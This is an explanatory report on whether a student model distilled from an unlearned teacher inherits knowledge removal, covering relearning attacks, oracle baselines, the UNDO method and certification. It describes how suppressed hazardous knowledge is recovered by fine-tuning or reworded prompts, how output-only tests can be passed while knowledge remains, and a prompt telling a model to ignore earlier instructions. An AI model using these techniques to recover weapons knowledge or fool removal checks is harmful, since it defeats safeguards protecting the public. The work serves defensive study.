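# Whether a Model Distilled from an Unlearned Teacher Inherits Its Knowledge Removal

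## Unlearning, distillation and knowledge-removal certificates

Machine unlearning methods change a trained AI model so that it no longer shows particular knowledge, such as one person's records, the text of a novel or the steps for making a pathogen. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to get a smaller, cheaper model that behaves like a large one. When a developer unlearns something in a model and then distils it, whether the student also lacks the knowledge depends on what unlearning changed inside the teacher and what the student's training transfers.

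Unlearning began as a response to privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, lets people demand that a company delete their personal data. Deleting a record from a database does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it, and retraining the model without the record is expensive. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) describe how the aim widened with generative models, from removing the influence of chosen training records to also keeping chosen content out of a model's outputs. They argue that these are different goals and that success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

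### What unlearning does to a model

A developer starts with a forget set of examples containing the knowledge to remove and a retain set containing what the model should keep. In privacy work, the two sets divide the original training data. In work on dangerous capabilities, they are curated samples that need not come from the training data, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

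The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training for a short while on the new examples. One common method, gradient difference, minimises

Loss = −L(forget) + L(retain)

where each L is the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. Lowering the total makes predictions worse on the forget set and keeps them good on the retain set. Another method, maximum entropy, pushes the model towards giving every possible next word the same probability when the text comes from the forget set. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works further inside, driving the model's internal activations on forget text towards a random direction.

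A loss on outputs can fall in more than one way. Training may destroy whatever in the weights encodes the knowledge, or it may leave that encoding in place and cut it off from the output. Suppression means that the model no longer shows the knowledge but its weights still hold it. Removal means that the weights give no head start in regaining the knowledge, compared with a model that never had it. (Bogen and colleagues use "removal" differently, for leaving data out before training begins.)

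Suppose a developer trains model A on a hundred facts about an invented country, such as which lake its main river runs into, and then uses unlearning to remove them. Model B was never trained on the facts. Both models can only guess when asked about them, and they score equally poorly on all hundred questions. Someone then fine-tunes both models on the facts. Model A answers 90 of the questions correctly after 20 training steps, while model B needs 400 steps to reach the same score. Model A learns faster because its weights still held information about the facts, which the first test did not detect.

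Measured gaps are often smaller than that. *Lost but not erased* (2026) tested speech models that switched from one language to another during training, as a child adopted abroad does. When trained on the lost language again, the models reached 70% accuracy in 12.8% fewer steps than control models that had started with a different language. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the earliest layers, so the trace was in a specific part of the network.

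Most published unlearning methods appear to suppress knowledge rather than remove it, and sometimes prompting alone can show this. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) reports a Microsoft Research study in which models could pass standard forgetting tests but give different results once researchers reworded the questions and prompted strategically. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

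Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, instead looked inside the network by fitting a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell memorised text from a close paraphrase. They applied five published unlearning methods to a small transformer that had memorised one sentence, and the probe still scored perfectly. Probe results need careful interpretation, however, because in a test on a different model, an untrained network with random weights produced more than half as much signal as the trained one. Probes also don't measure how much work an attacker would need to do to bring the knowledge back.

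### The relearning attack and the oracle model

A relearning attack measures how much training it takes to recover unlearned knowledge. The tester fine-tunes the model on forget-set examples and checks every few steps how much of the knowledge has returned. Results depend heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, so Lee and colleagues ran their attacks at ten different rates and reported the attacker's best result at each check.

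Training on the forget set also teaches it, so recovered answers may come from the attack rather than from knowledge that survived unlearning. One remedy is to train on only a sample. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), the models unlearned a tenth of their dataset, and the attack used a random tenth of that portion. If a model recovers answers outside the sample, the attack's data cannot easily explain them. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested relearning at a realistic model size, using versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned the biology and cybersecurity questions of WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge useful for weapons. A modest amount of fine-tuning raised accuracy by 27 percentage points after RMU and by 30 after an adaptive variant of RMU. Some models resisted the attack only because unlearning had severely damaged them, so a relearning result means little without the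 model's score on the retain set.

Any model will eventually learn the forget set if trained on it, so the unlearned model's relearning speed has to be compared with a baseline. The baseline is usually an oracle model, trained from the start on the same data with the forget material filtered out. If the unlearned model relearns no faster than the oracle learns, that is evidence that the knowledge was removed.

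Because training is partly random, a reference model's scores vary from one training run to the next. When Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, trained their reference model repeatedly, the scores for individual facts varied by as much as 0.93 nats (units of log-probability) at the 90th percentile, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.5 in the probability of an answer. Two reference models can therefore differ by that much even if neither has hidden knowledge.

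An oracle may also infer some of what was left out of its training data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image model that could produce something like Spiderman without ever having seen a picture of him. Other models can also be more resistant to relearning than the oracle. *DETER* (2026), using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge in models of up to a billion parameters, found that suppressing the subject throughout pretraining made it substantially harder to fine-tune back in than filtering alone did. Matching the oracle therefore shows that the forget data left no head start in relearning, but not that an attacker will find the knowledge hard to teach.

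### Distillation, step by step

Distillation begins with an input text, say "For the headache she took". The teacher computes a score for every word in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T)

Here z(w) is the score of word w, the sum runs over all words v, and T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature flattens them without changing their order, so that unlikely words count for more in training. (Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but whole words make the example easier to follow.)

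The student reads the same text and produces its own probabilities, q. The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) · ln( p(w) / q(w) )

With a vocabulary of three words the whole calculation fits in a table.

| Next word | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 1 | Term in the loss, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aspirin | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.50) = 0.2355 |
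| tea | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.30) = −0.0811 |
| gravel | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.20) = −0.0693 |

The terms add up to 0.0851. The loss reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Its slope with respect to each of the student's scores is q − p, so a training step raises the score of "aspirin" in proportion to 0.2 and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.1 each. Training repeats this at every position in the text, often billions of times.

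This version is the forward KL, which weights each word's term in the loss by the teacher's probability for that word. The penalty is large when the teacher assigns a word a substantial probability and the student assigns it almost none. When the teacher's probability is close to zero, that word's term is also close to zero.

The teacher's full list of probabilities, when used as a target, is called soft labels. Many people who train students don't have access to it and have only sampled tokens, which are text the teacher generated by drawing one word at a time from its probabilities. If the draw is "aspirin", the student's loss is −ln 0.50 = 0.69, and the push on the three scores is +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, as if the teacher had given "aspirin" a probability of 1. Over very many draws, the pushes average out to the soft-label values of +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1.

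Real training sets are finite, so sampled text can miss rare words. A word with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of never appearing in a thousand draws, whereas soft labels include its probability every time.

A student's initial weights also matter. Some students start with random weights, while others start as a copy of the teacher or of a model from which the teacher also descends. Lee and colleagues found that randomly initialized students could lack knowledge that remained hidden in an unlearned teacher.

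### What a certificate has to state

A developer who distils an unlearned model may want to assure customers or a regulator that the knowledge is gone. A knowledge-removal certificate is a statement by a responsible party that a named model lacks specified knowledge, based on stated tests or a stated proof. A usable certificate must specify four things.

- **The model.** Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, tie their certificates to the exact file considered for release. Any repair or re-encoding that changes the file makes a new object, which needs certifying again.
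- **The knowledge.** A list of records is easy to specify, and "how to make a toxin" is much harder. A standards proposal posted by the Bureau of Indian Standards adds that developers often do not know which data a model holds in the first place.
- **The tests or the proof.** Tests need pass marks, and a proof needs its assumptions written out.
- **The attacker.** A black-box attacker can only send prompts. A white-box attacker holds the weights and can fine-tune them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) rates suppression as a defence against black-box attackers under standard conditions only, and the Microsoft results suggest that even this is generous once the attacker rewords the question.

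A certificate based on tests can reject a model that never saw the forget set or accept one that still has the knowledge. Yang and Yeung tried a certificate with fixed pass marks on their own retrained reference model, which had never seen the forget set. The reference passed in 1 of 45 combinations of model and random seed, because the pass marks were stricter than retraining could meet. They also got a model past all of their output tests, which use only the model's output probabilities, in 12 of the 45 cases by subtracting 10 from the scores of the forbidden answers, which leaves the knowledge untouched. An outside auditor also generally has no model trained without the data to compare against, as *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) observes.

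A proof-based certificate replaces the pass mark with a mathematical bound on how far the unlearned model can be from a retrained one. Zhao and colleagues, for example, certify that the released parameters lie within a preset distance of those that exact retraining would give. Such a bound holds whatever test questions are chosen, provided its assumptions are met. Those assumptions are demanding, however, and the worked cases in that paper are simple output layers on top of a frozen network. Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all methods with such proofs come from supervised learning and do not carry over directly to generative models. Some researchers also offer cryptographic proofs that a deletion procedure ran as described, but these do not establish whether the procedure worked.

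As of December 2026, no body appears to issue knowledge-removal certificates. No such scheme is visible at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the engineers' association IEEE or the US Federal Trade Commission. Existing AI certificates cover other things. The inspection company SGS announced one for how a firm manages its data in *World's First ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification for AI Data Quality Management* (2025). Auditdata's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate (2026) covers how the Danish company operates and states that it does not authorise product labelling.

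Regulators have sometimes gone further than asking for proof of removal. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) describe a 2021 settlement in which the Federal Trade Commission made the photo-app company Everalbum delete every model it had built with its users' biometric data, so nobody had to certify that the data's influence had been removed from a model.

*How do we develop a certification scheme?*, guidance from Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists what an issuer would need: criteria, audit and testing methods, and a manual for running the scheme. For knowledge removal, the criteria would have to specify which model a certificate covers, since a student is a separate model from its teacher, with its own weights. Knowledge can get into those weights in four ways. The student's starting weights may already hold it. The teacher's probabilities may reveal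 it, even if the teacher never writes it out. The training text may contain it, whatever probabilities the teacher assigns to that text. It may also pass through seemingly unrelated data, as a teacher's traits do in subliminal learning.

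## Training a fresh student on an unlearned teacher

A fresh student starts with random weights, so any knowledge it has after training must have come from that training. This makes it the simplest case for testing whether an unlearned teacher passes on knowledge that it retains but no longer shows. The main evidence is a pair of experiments that Lee and colleagues released in June 2025 and presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year. In the first, the teacher had never learned the forget material, which let the researchers isolate the effect of the student's starting weights. In the second, the teachers had learned the material and then gone through unlearning.

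### The oracle-matching experiment

The researchers trained every model from scratch, so they knew what data went into each one. The language test aimed to remove knowledge of Korean while keeping knowledge of English, and it used a scaled-down version of Google's Gemma 2 with 100 million parameters. The base model was trained on about two billion tokens of web text, half English and half Korean. The oracle had the same architecture but was trained only on English, about a billion tokens.

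The arithmetic test used a 300-million-parameter version of the model. A program generated a million problems, some written as equations and some as word problems about things like sharing cookies. Addition and subtraction used whole numbers up to 50. Multiplication and division used factors up to 20, and division never left a remainder. The base model trained on ordinary English text and all four operations, while the oracle trained on English text and only addition and subtraction.

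In each test, the researchers then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's probabilities at each position in the full mixture of text, including the forget material. One student began as a copy of the base model, so it could already handle Korean, or multiplication and division, while the other was fresh. On Korean text, both were trained to match the predictions of a model that had never been trained on Korean.

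Both students came to match the oracle almost perfectly, with a KL divergence close to zero. The researchers then ran a relearning attack on all three models, fine-tuning each on forget material for 500 steps, measuring it every five steps, and varying the learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.001. In the language test, each run used about eight million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean in the base model's original training data. The student that began as the base model regained the lost ability rapidly, while the fresh student and the oracle learned it slowly, at roughly the same rate.

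An unlearning method that works on outputs can at best reproduce the outputs of a model that never learned the material. The first student matched those outputs and still had a large head start in relearning. It would probably have passed an output test, even one that compared its full probabilities word by word with those of a true oracle. However, the match held on text like the training text, and an unusual prompt might still have revealed a difference between the two models.

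*RULER* (2026) found the same gap between a model's outputs and its internal state in Bad Teacher, a method that trains an already trained model to imitate a network with random weights on the records it should forget. Only the teacher has random weights, so the student is not fresh. The method passed output tests at all three sizes of forget set, but measurements of the model's internal representations still found statistically significant traces.

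The fresh student relearned Korean no faster than the oracle, even though it was given Korean text throughout its distillation and the oracle was never trained on any. That exposure evidently gave it little or no advantage in relearning, because the teacher's targets for the text contained almost nothing about Korean.

### Unlearning first, then distilling

In the second experiment, called Unlearn-and-Distill, the teacher was the base model after ordinary unlearning, because a developer who already had an oracle would not need to unlearn anything. The researchers used three unlearning methods, each with its own loss.

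| Method | Loss that training minimises | Korean loss afterwards (3.47 before) | English loss afterwards (4.94 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference (GradDiff) | −L(forget) + L(retain) | 35.13 | 5.08 |
| Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) | −H(forget) + L(retain) | 12.38 | 4.99 |
| RMU | ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖² | 7.27 to 11.28 | 5.46 to 9.85 |

L is the cross-entropy, as before. H is the entropy of the model's predictions, −Σ p(w) ln p(w), which is largest when every token has the same probability. In the RMU formula, h is the activations at a chosen layer of the model during unlearning, and h₀ is the original model's activations at the same layer. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far the activations should move along it, and α sets how strongly training protects the retain set. The RMU figures are ranges because they cover all eight learning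 rates the researchers tried. The gentlest setting damaged English the least but also suppressed Korean the least.

The MaxEnt figure of 12.38 is easier to interpret than it looks. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Gemma 2 chooses among about 256,000 tokens. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each of them 1/256,000, so its loss is ln 256,000, or about 12.45, whatever the next token turns out to be. The base model's Korean loss of 3.47 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in 32. After unlearning, the figure was about one in 238,000. On Korean text the teacher was doing barely better than a uniform guess, while its English had hardly changed. (The base model's loss was lower on Korean than on English, but this doesn't mean that it knew Korean better. The tokenizer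 splits the two languages into different-sized pieces, which makes their losses hard to compare.)

GradDiff took the loss far past that point. A loss of 35 means the model gave the right token a probability of less than one in a thousand trillion, which is much worse than guessing. In principle, a model could reach this loss by identifying the right token and assigning it a tiny probability, and a student might learn Korean from such a teacher by inverting its predictions. But a model with no knowledge of Korean could reach the same loss by putting nearly all its probability on a token that never appears in Korean text, so the loss alone does not distinguish the two cases.

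In the arithmetic test, MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. The procedure took at most ten training steps. With so little training, it is much more plausible that MaxEnt disconnected the skill from the output than that it dismantled the skill.

The researchers then used soft labels to distill each unlearned teacher into a fresh student with the same architecture. Each student was trained on the same mixture of text as the base model in pretraining, for the same number of steps. Finally, they attacked each teacher, its student and the oracle the same way as before.

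The student resisted relearning better than its teacher with all three unlearning methods in both tests. In some cases it was nearly as resistant as the oracle. It fell most clearly short of the oracle with RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher's suppression was weak and the student relearned quickly.

The attack had some effect on every student and on the oracle. According to one of the researchers, the arithmetic oracle reached about 50% accuracy on multiplication and division during the attack, although it had not been trained on either before.

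### Why the hidden knowledge stays behind

In ordinary pretraining, the target at each position is the actual next token, and a model trained on a billion tokens of Korean learns vocabulary and grammar from those targets. In distillation, the student still receives the Korean text as input, but its targets are the teacher's probabilities, so the loss at each position no longer depends on the actual next token.

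With a perfect MaxEnt teacher, the target probability would be 1/256,000 for every token after every piece of Korean text. A student can match that target by learning to recognise Korean and spreading its probability evenly. Nothing in its training rewards it for learning which words tend to follow which. Lee and his co-authors compare the student to someone in an algebra class whose teacher pretends not to know any algebra.

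The same reasoning explains why the copy of the base model kept its Korean in the first experiment. Once its outputs matched the oracle's, the gradient of the loss was zero, so training stopped changing the weights even though they still encoded Korean. Training on this loss doesn't build knowledge that the teacher doesn't show, but it also doesn't reliably erase that knowledge from a student that already has it.

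A toy model with two weights illustrates this. Its output is a × b, where a represents stored knowledge and b represents the connection that carries the knowledge to the output. The base model has a = 3 and b = 1, so it outputs 3. We then train it to output 0 by taking small steps down the slope of ½(ab)². Each step changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a. Because a is larger, b falls much faster. When b reaches about 0, a is still about 2.8. The output is now correct and the slope is zero, so training stops with nearly all of the stored knowledge still there.

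A fresh model might start with a = 0.1 and b = 0.1. Its output is 0.01, so close to 0 that the same training hardly changes it. The two models' outputs are then almost the same. Suppose an attacker trains both to output 3, with a learning rate of 0.01. The earlier model gets within 10% of the target in about 25 steps, because it only has to rebuild b. The fresh model needs about 130, because it has to build both weights up from near 0.

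Real networks are much less tidy than this, and the experiments do not show where in the weights the Korean survived. In a later personal account, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, the paper's first author, Bruce Lee, argues that a network learns structure useful for prediction, and that many abilities share this structure rather than each having its own part of the network. Unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly, so later fine-tuning can reconnect the remaining structure more easily than it could build new structure.

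Lee also speculates about why a fresh student doesn't arrive at the hidden ability by another path. He suggests that neural networks mostly interpolate between the examples they have seen. If the teacher's outputs cover only permitted behaviour, the student learns that behaviour, and the hidden ability may lie outside it. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly. The explanation is more convincing for some kinds of knowledge than for others. A model can infer very little Korean vocabulary from English, but multiplication is repeated addition, so a more capable student might work it out from the arithmetic it was permitted to learn.

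Lee et al. accept that a capable enough model might work out removed knowledge by reasoning or using tools. They reply that this takes more visible effort, which a monitor could catch, and that some details, such as the security arrangements at a particular data centre, are hard to deduce. This is a reasonable case for removing knowledge as one safeguard among several. However, a student that lacks a piece of knowledge when training ends could still produce it later.

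A teacher's soft labels contain far more information than the text it would write. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found that students could learn a teacher's memorised data from its soft labels, even when those data were missing from the students' own training. A MaxEnt teacher can pass on little this way about Korean text because its outputs there are nearly uniform, but a teacher that suppresses knowledge less thoroughly could pass on more.

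### The comparison with data filtering

After the paper came out, Fabien Roger, who had co-written an earlier study of whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights, objected in an online discussion with its authors. He thought that, roughly, a model after RMU produces noise if a text looks harmful and otherwise behaves as it did before. Such a model would contain a classifier that separates forget material from everything else, so distilling from it would be much like running a classifier over the training data and discarding whatever it flags.

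If Roger is right, the method mainly saves computation, since one model serves as both classifier and teacher. He suggested that there were better ways to do this, such as attaching a small classifier to the teacher and reusing the calculations the teacher has already done.

Addie Foote, one of the paper's authors, replied that a student in distillation learns from the teacher's predictions and not from the text itself. Suppose a teacher has learned that a company has data centres in two cities, and the developer wants to remove the information about the second. A filter deletes every sentence that mentions the second city but leaves a harmless one saying that the company has a data centre in the first. Where the city's name belongs in that sentence, the teacher gives high probability to both cities, so the student learns about both. Filtering the text does not help here because the information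 is in the teacher's probabilities, which unlearning is supposed to change.

Roger accepted the general point but doubted that it applied to RMU. He argued that if RMU leaves a model's predictions almost unchanged on any text it does not recognise as harmful, the unlearned teacher will also name both cities. He was only about 60% confident in this and asked whether the authors had tested it, which they had not. Foote expected that small differences in the probabilities on harmless text would matter.

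Another argument in the paper was that unlearning needs fewer labels. Filtering a whole training set means deciding about every document in it, while unlearning needs labelled examples amounting to roughly 0.01% of the pretraining data. Roger answered that a developer could train a classifier on the same small sample and use it to label the rest, which seems right. Unlearning still has a narrower advantage, which is that a developer can look at what a finished model does and suppress the behaviour that turns out to be dangerous, without predicting which documents will produce it. Roger thought that even this was worth less than it seemed. Because unlearning is shallow, a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still predict the relevant technical text accurately. The developer would have to check its predictions on that text too, which is about as much work as checking a classifier.

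The published experiments cannot settle the dispute. Korean has its own script, so a filter that looked only at the characters would separate it from English almost perfectly, and both approaches should succeed. Foote reported that filtering the text before distilling from the original teacher did work for the two languages. It failed in an informal test on simple children's stories, where forget and retain material look alike. Distilling from an unlearned teacher also failed in a test on such stories, as Roger's account would predict.

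The objection matters less for what a student inherits than for the method's novelty. On either account, a fresh student does not learn what the teacher's outputs leave out. But if unlearning works largely as a classifier, the teacher gives its original predictions wherever it fails to detect forget material, and the student learns from them as it would from predictions on any other text. Testing the teacher on a short list of dangerous questions would not reveal how often this happened across billions of training tokens.

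### Scale, cost and later work

The models in these experiments were very small. The larger had 300 million parameters, and the language model was trained on two billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Google used for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Larger models learn more from each example, and it is not obvious which way that would shift the result. A larger student might learn more from small differences in the teacher's probabilities, but a larger teacher might separate forget material from retain material more cleanly and so leave fewer of those differences.

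Every fresh student also had the same architecture and size as its teacher, so the experiments do not cover distillation into a smaller model, although the explanation above does not depend on the sizes being equal. The students learned from full probabilities, so the results do not directly cover students that learn from sampled text. The forget material was a whole language or a pair of arithmetic operations, whereas knowledge of a particular toxin would be spread more thinly through the training data and mixed with chemistry that the developer wants to keep.

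The researchers tested their students against only one attack, relearning. They note that others in the field regard fine-tuning as the strongest way to bring out hidden knowledge, but they do not rule out that another technique would work. This is a fairly small worry for a fresh student, since an attack that only draws out stored knowledge can succeed only if the weights contain that knowledge.

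The compute required is a more practical obstacle. Because each student trained for as many steps as its teacher had in pretraining, the method took about as much compute as training a new model on filtered data. One commenter had expected distillation to need about a tenth of that. The authors were also surprised and offered two possible reasons. They had left the temperature at 1, and a different setting might have sped up learning. They had also kept pretraining unusually short, which made the compute for distillation look large by comparison. A company that plans to distil a model anyway would need extra compute only for the unlearning step.

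Lee draws a stronger conclusion from this in *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*. He suspects that no low-compute method will ever robustly remove knowledge from a finished model, because doing so means rebuilding structure that many abilities share. He thinks the knowledge can be kept out by never training on the material, or removed by damaging the network so badly that the structure no longer exists. But even heavy damage may not work, he adds, so developers would still have to test the model with relearning attacks.

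Later work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) introduced MCU, which targets minor components of a model's internal representations and needs no fresh student. Adding MCU to RMU and to another unlearning method reduced the accuracy that models regained on WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions under attack, with little or no loss of general ability. This counts against the strongest reading of Lee's claim, since a method that takes little compute made relearning harder. But regaining less accuracy than with RMU alone is a lower standard than matching an oracle, and RMU is a weak baseline.

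In the same discussion, Roger also suggested applying unlearning losses to harmful text throughout pretraining instead of just skipping it. Broadly the same approach later outperformed filtering in the DETER experiments. A student of a MaxEnt teacher gets somewhat similar treatment, since its training targets on forget material actively teach it to be uncertain. In Lee's experiments, however, this did not make the students clearly more resistant than the oracle.

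As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Unlearn-and-Distill with a fresh student, or a test of it on a larger model. Some later papers combine unlearning with distillation but address a different question. In *DUET* (2026), the teacher is a model with a prefix in its prompt that makes it refuse questions about Harry Potter. With the prefix, the model scored 4.5 on 500 questions, compared with 40 for a model with no prefix, but a further prompt telling it to ignore earlier instructions brought the score back to 37.6. The refusals were harder to override once they were distilled into a student's weights. However, that student appears to start from pretrained weights, and weights can still hold an answer that a prompt fails to bring out.

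The evidence for using fresh students therefore comes from one research group's experiments with two small test beds. The results are consistent across three unlearning methods, and there is a clear reason to expect them, so the basic finding is probably sound. It is still unknown how well it holds for dangerous knowledge in a large model. When Lee and his co-authors moved to a 2-billion-parameter model and the WMDP questions, they lacked the resources to train a fresh student, so they used a partly damaged copy of the teacher.

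## Knowledge in the student's starting weights

The word "distilled" describes how a developer trained a model but doesn't specify what the model's weights held when that training began. In the oracle-matching experiment, two students learned from the same teacher on the same text, but only the one with random starting weights started without any knowledge of Korean.

*Towards a Small Language Model Lifecycle Framework* (2025) lists three ways to make a small model: train a new design from scratch, compress a larger model, or continue from an existing one. Lee and colleagues added a fourth, damaging a copy of the unlearned teacher and repairing it by distillation.

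### Random weights

Google's Gemma models are the nearest production example of fresh students. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) reports that Google pretrained the Gemma 3 family by distillation, using 12 trillion tokens for the 12-billion-parameter version. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pretraining process and reports that the team trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model from scratch. That model is therefore probably a fresh student, although the report's account of pretraining does not name a teacher.

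The experiments with fresh students suggest that such a model would not inherit the hidden knowledge if Google had first unlearned something in the teacher. This is a long extrapolation, since 12 trillion tokens is 6,000 times as many as the largest of those experiments used.

### A noised copy of the teacher

Training a fresh student costs about as much as pretraining, so Lee and colleagues looked for something cheaper. Their method is called Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, or UNDO. The developer first applies ordinary unlearning, then copies the unlearned model and damages every weight in the copy. The undamaged model then serves as the teacher, and distillation repairs the copy until it does nearly as well as the teacher on the retain set. This formula sets the damage:

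new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × noise

The mixing coefficient α, from 0 to 1, sets the fraction of each old weight to discard. The noise scale β sets the size of the random noise, which comes from Xavier initialization, a standard method for choosing a new network's starting weights. Suppose one weight in the unlearned model is 0.50 and the random draw for it is −0.30.

| α | β | Part from the old weight | Part from the noise | New weight |
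|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.400 | −0.006 | 0.394 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.200 | −0.018 | 0.182 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.100 | −0.024 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.300 | −0.300 |

In the last row, none of the old weight remains, so the student is fresh. The researchers mostly used β = 0.1, so shrinking the weights caused most of the damage to them. Changing β had much less effect than changing α, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

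The toy model whose output is a × b helps explain why the repair restores some abilities and not others. In a version with two skills, each skill has its own pair of weights. The skill to keep has a = 3 and b = 1, so its output is 3. The suppressed skill has a = 2.8 and b = 0, so its output is 0. With α = 0.6, and ignoring the noise, every weight falls to 40% of its value. The first skill's output drops to 0.48, and distillation trains it back up to 3. The second skill's output is still 0, which already matches the teacher, so distillation doesn't change its weights and a stays at 1.12. An attacker now needs about 70 steps to restore the suppressed skill, compared with about 25 before the damage and about 130 for a fresh model. In a real network the two skills would share weights, so a long repair might also overwrite some of what remains of the suppressed skill.

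The researchers tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8 on their Korean and arithmetic models, with MaxEnt as the unlearning method. They stopped each repair when the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data. They scored robustness on a scale where 0% means the student relearns as easily as the unlearned teacher and 100% means it resists relearning as well as the oracle.

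Robustness and training time both rose with α. For Korean, robustness grew roughly in proportion to the compute used, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. For arithmetic, robustness improved meaningfully only from about α = 0.55. At α = 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the pretraining data for Korean and 20% for arithmetic.

Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute. They measured compute in training steps, which somewhat understates what UNDO uses, because each distillation step also requires running the teacher on the text. By the usual rule of thumb, training on a text takes about three times as much arithmetic as running a model on it, so a teacher the same size as the student adds about a third to the arithmetic in each step. On that estimate, 60–80%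 of the steps requires roughly 80–107% of the arithmetic, which eliminates most of the saving.

### Whether partial robustness is worth its price

Roger, who had questioned how far unlearning before distillation differs from data filtering, found the UNDO results underwhelming. He would have liked to see near-perfect robustness for 1% of the pretraining compute, but getting halfway to the oracle's robustness took about 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch, which he called "brutally expensive".

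The authors agreed that this took a lot of compute, but replied that developers previously had no way to get part of the robustness for part of the compute. They also advised against treating the percentages as fixed, since companies may have faster ways to distil. Roger later acknowledged that he had overlooked one use of UNDO: a developer could run it with little compute as a trial before committing to a full distillation.

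This reply is fair with regard to compute, but a student with half the oracle's robustness is hard to certify. It keeps a head start in relearning the removed knowledge, and a certifier would have to say how large a head start is acceptable.

Both sides thought that noise aimed at the relevant weights might work better than noise spread over the whole network. Later work has also varied when the damage happens. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes shrinking the weights and adding noise repeatedly during unlearning, so that they drift towards the distribution of a newly initialized network. The UNDO researchers had tried something similar in less thorough tests and found that, for the same gain in robustness, the student recovered faster when they added all the noise at once.

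### The WMDP test

The Korean and arithmetic models were small enough for the researchers to repeat much of their pretraining. To test UNDO on dangerous knowledge, they used Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that Google had pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. They used MaxEnt or RMU to suppress the biology or cybersecurity knowledge covered by WMDP, then shrank every weight by a quarter (α = 0.25, β = 0). They repaired the model with 300 million tokens, 0.015% of what Google used. They didn't have Google's training data, so they used a mix of web pages, Wikipedia and instruction data.

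The relearning attacks were more varied than before, differing in training data, data format, text length and learning rate. Some also shrank and perturbed the weights slightly before fine-tuning, which was especially effective against one of the rival methods.

UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to relearning but reduced the models' general ability, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 0.25.

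| α (β = 0) | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

At α = 0.6, the setting that had worked well on the small models, Gemma never recovered and ended up no better than guessing.

In the Korean and arithmetic tests, UNDO clearly beat two other methods designed to resist relearning, RepNoise and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). RepNoise adds noise to a model's internal representations of the forget material, while SAM trains the model so that small changes to its weights have little effect on its outputs. On WMDP, UNDO only matched them. It gained robustness but lost accuracy on MMLU, and the other methods offered similar trade-offs.

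Lee and colleagues blame the short repair. More damage makes the student more robust but takes more training to repair, and they lacked the computing power for that training. If Gemma, like the language model at α = 0.6, needed 35% of its pretraining data, the repair would take 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used. They expect that a company with enough computing power and its own pretraining data would avoid the problem. The MMLU scores fit this explanation, but the experiment cannot confirm it, and a 2-billion-parameter model might behave differently from a small one even after a full repair. At α = 0.25, each weight also kept three quarters of its value, so the student was much closer to a copy of its teacher than to a fresh model.

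### A pruned copy

Pruning makes a network smaller by deleting some of its layers, neurons or channels. This hurts performance, so developers usually then distil the original model into the pruned one. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which describes a compressed Polish language model, gives the usual recipe, in which the student starts with the weights left after pruning and then learns to match the teacher's full probabilities.

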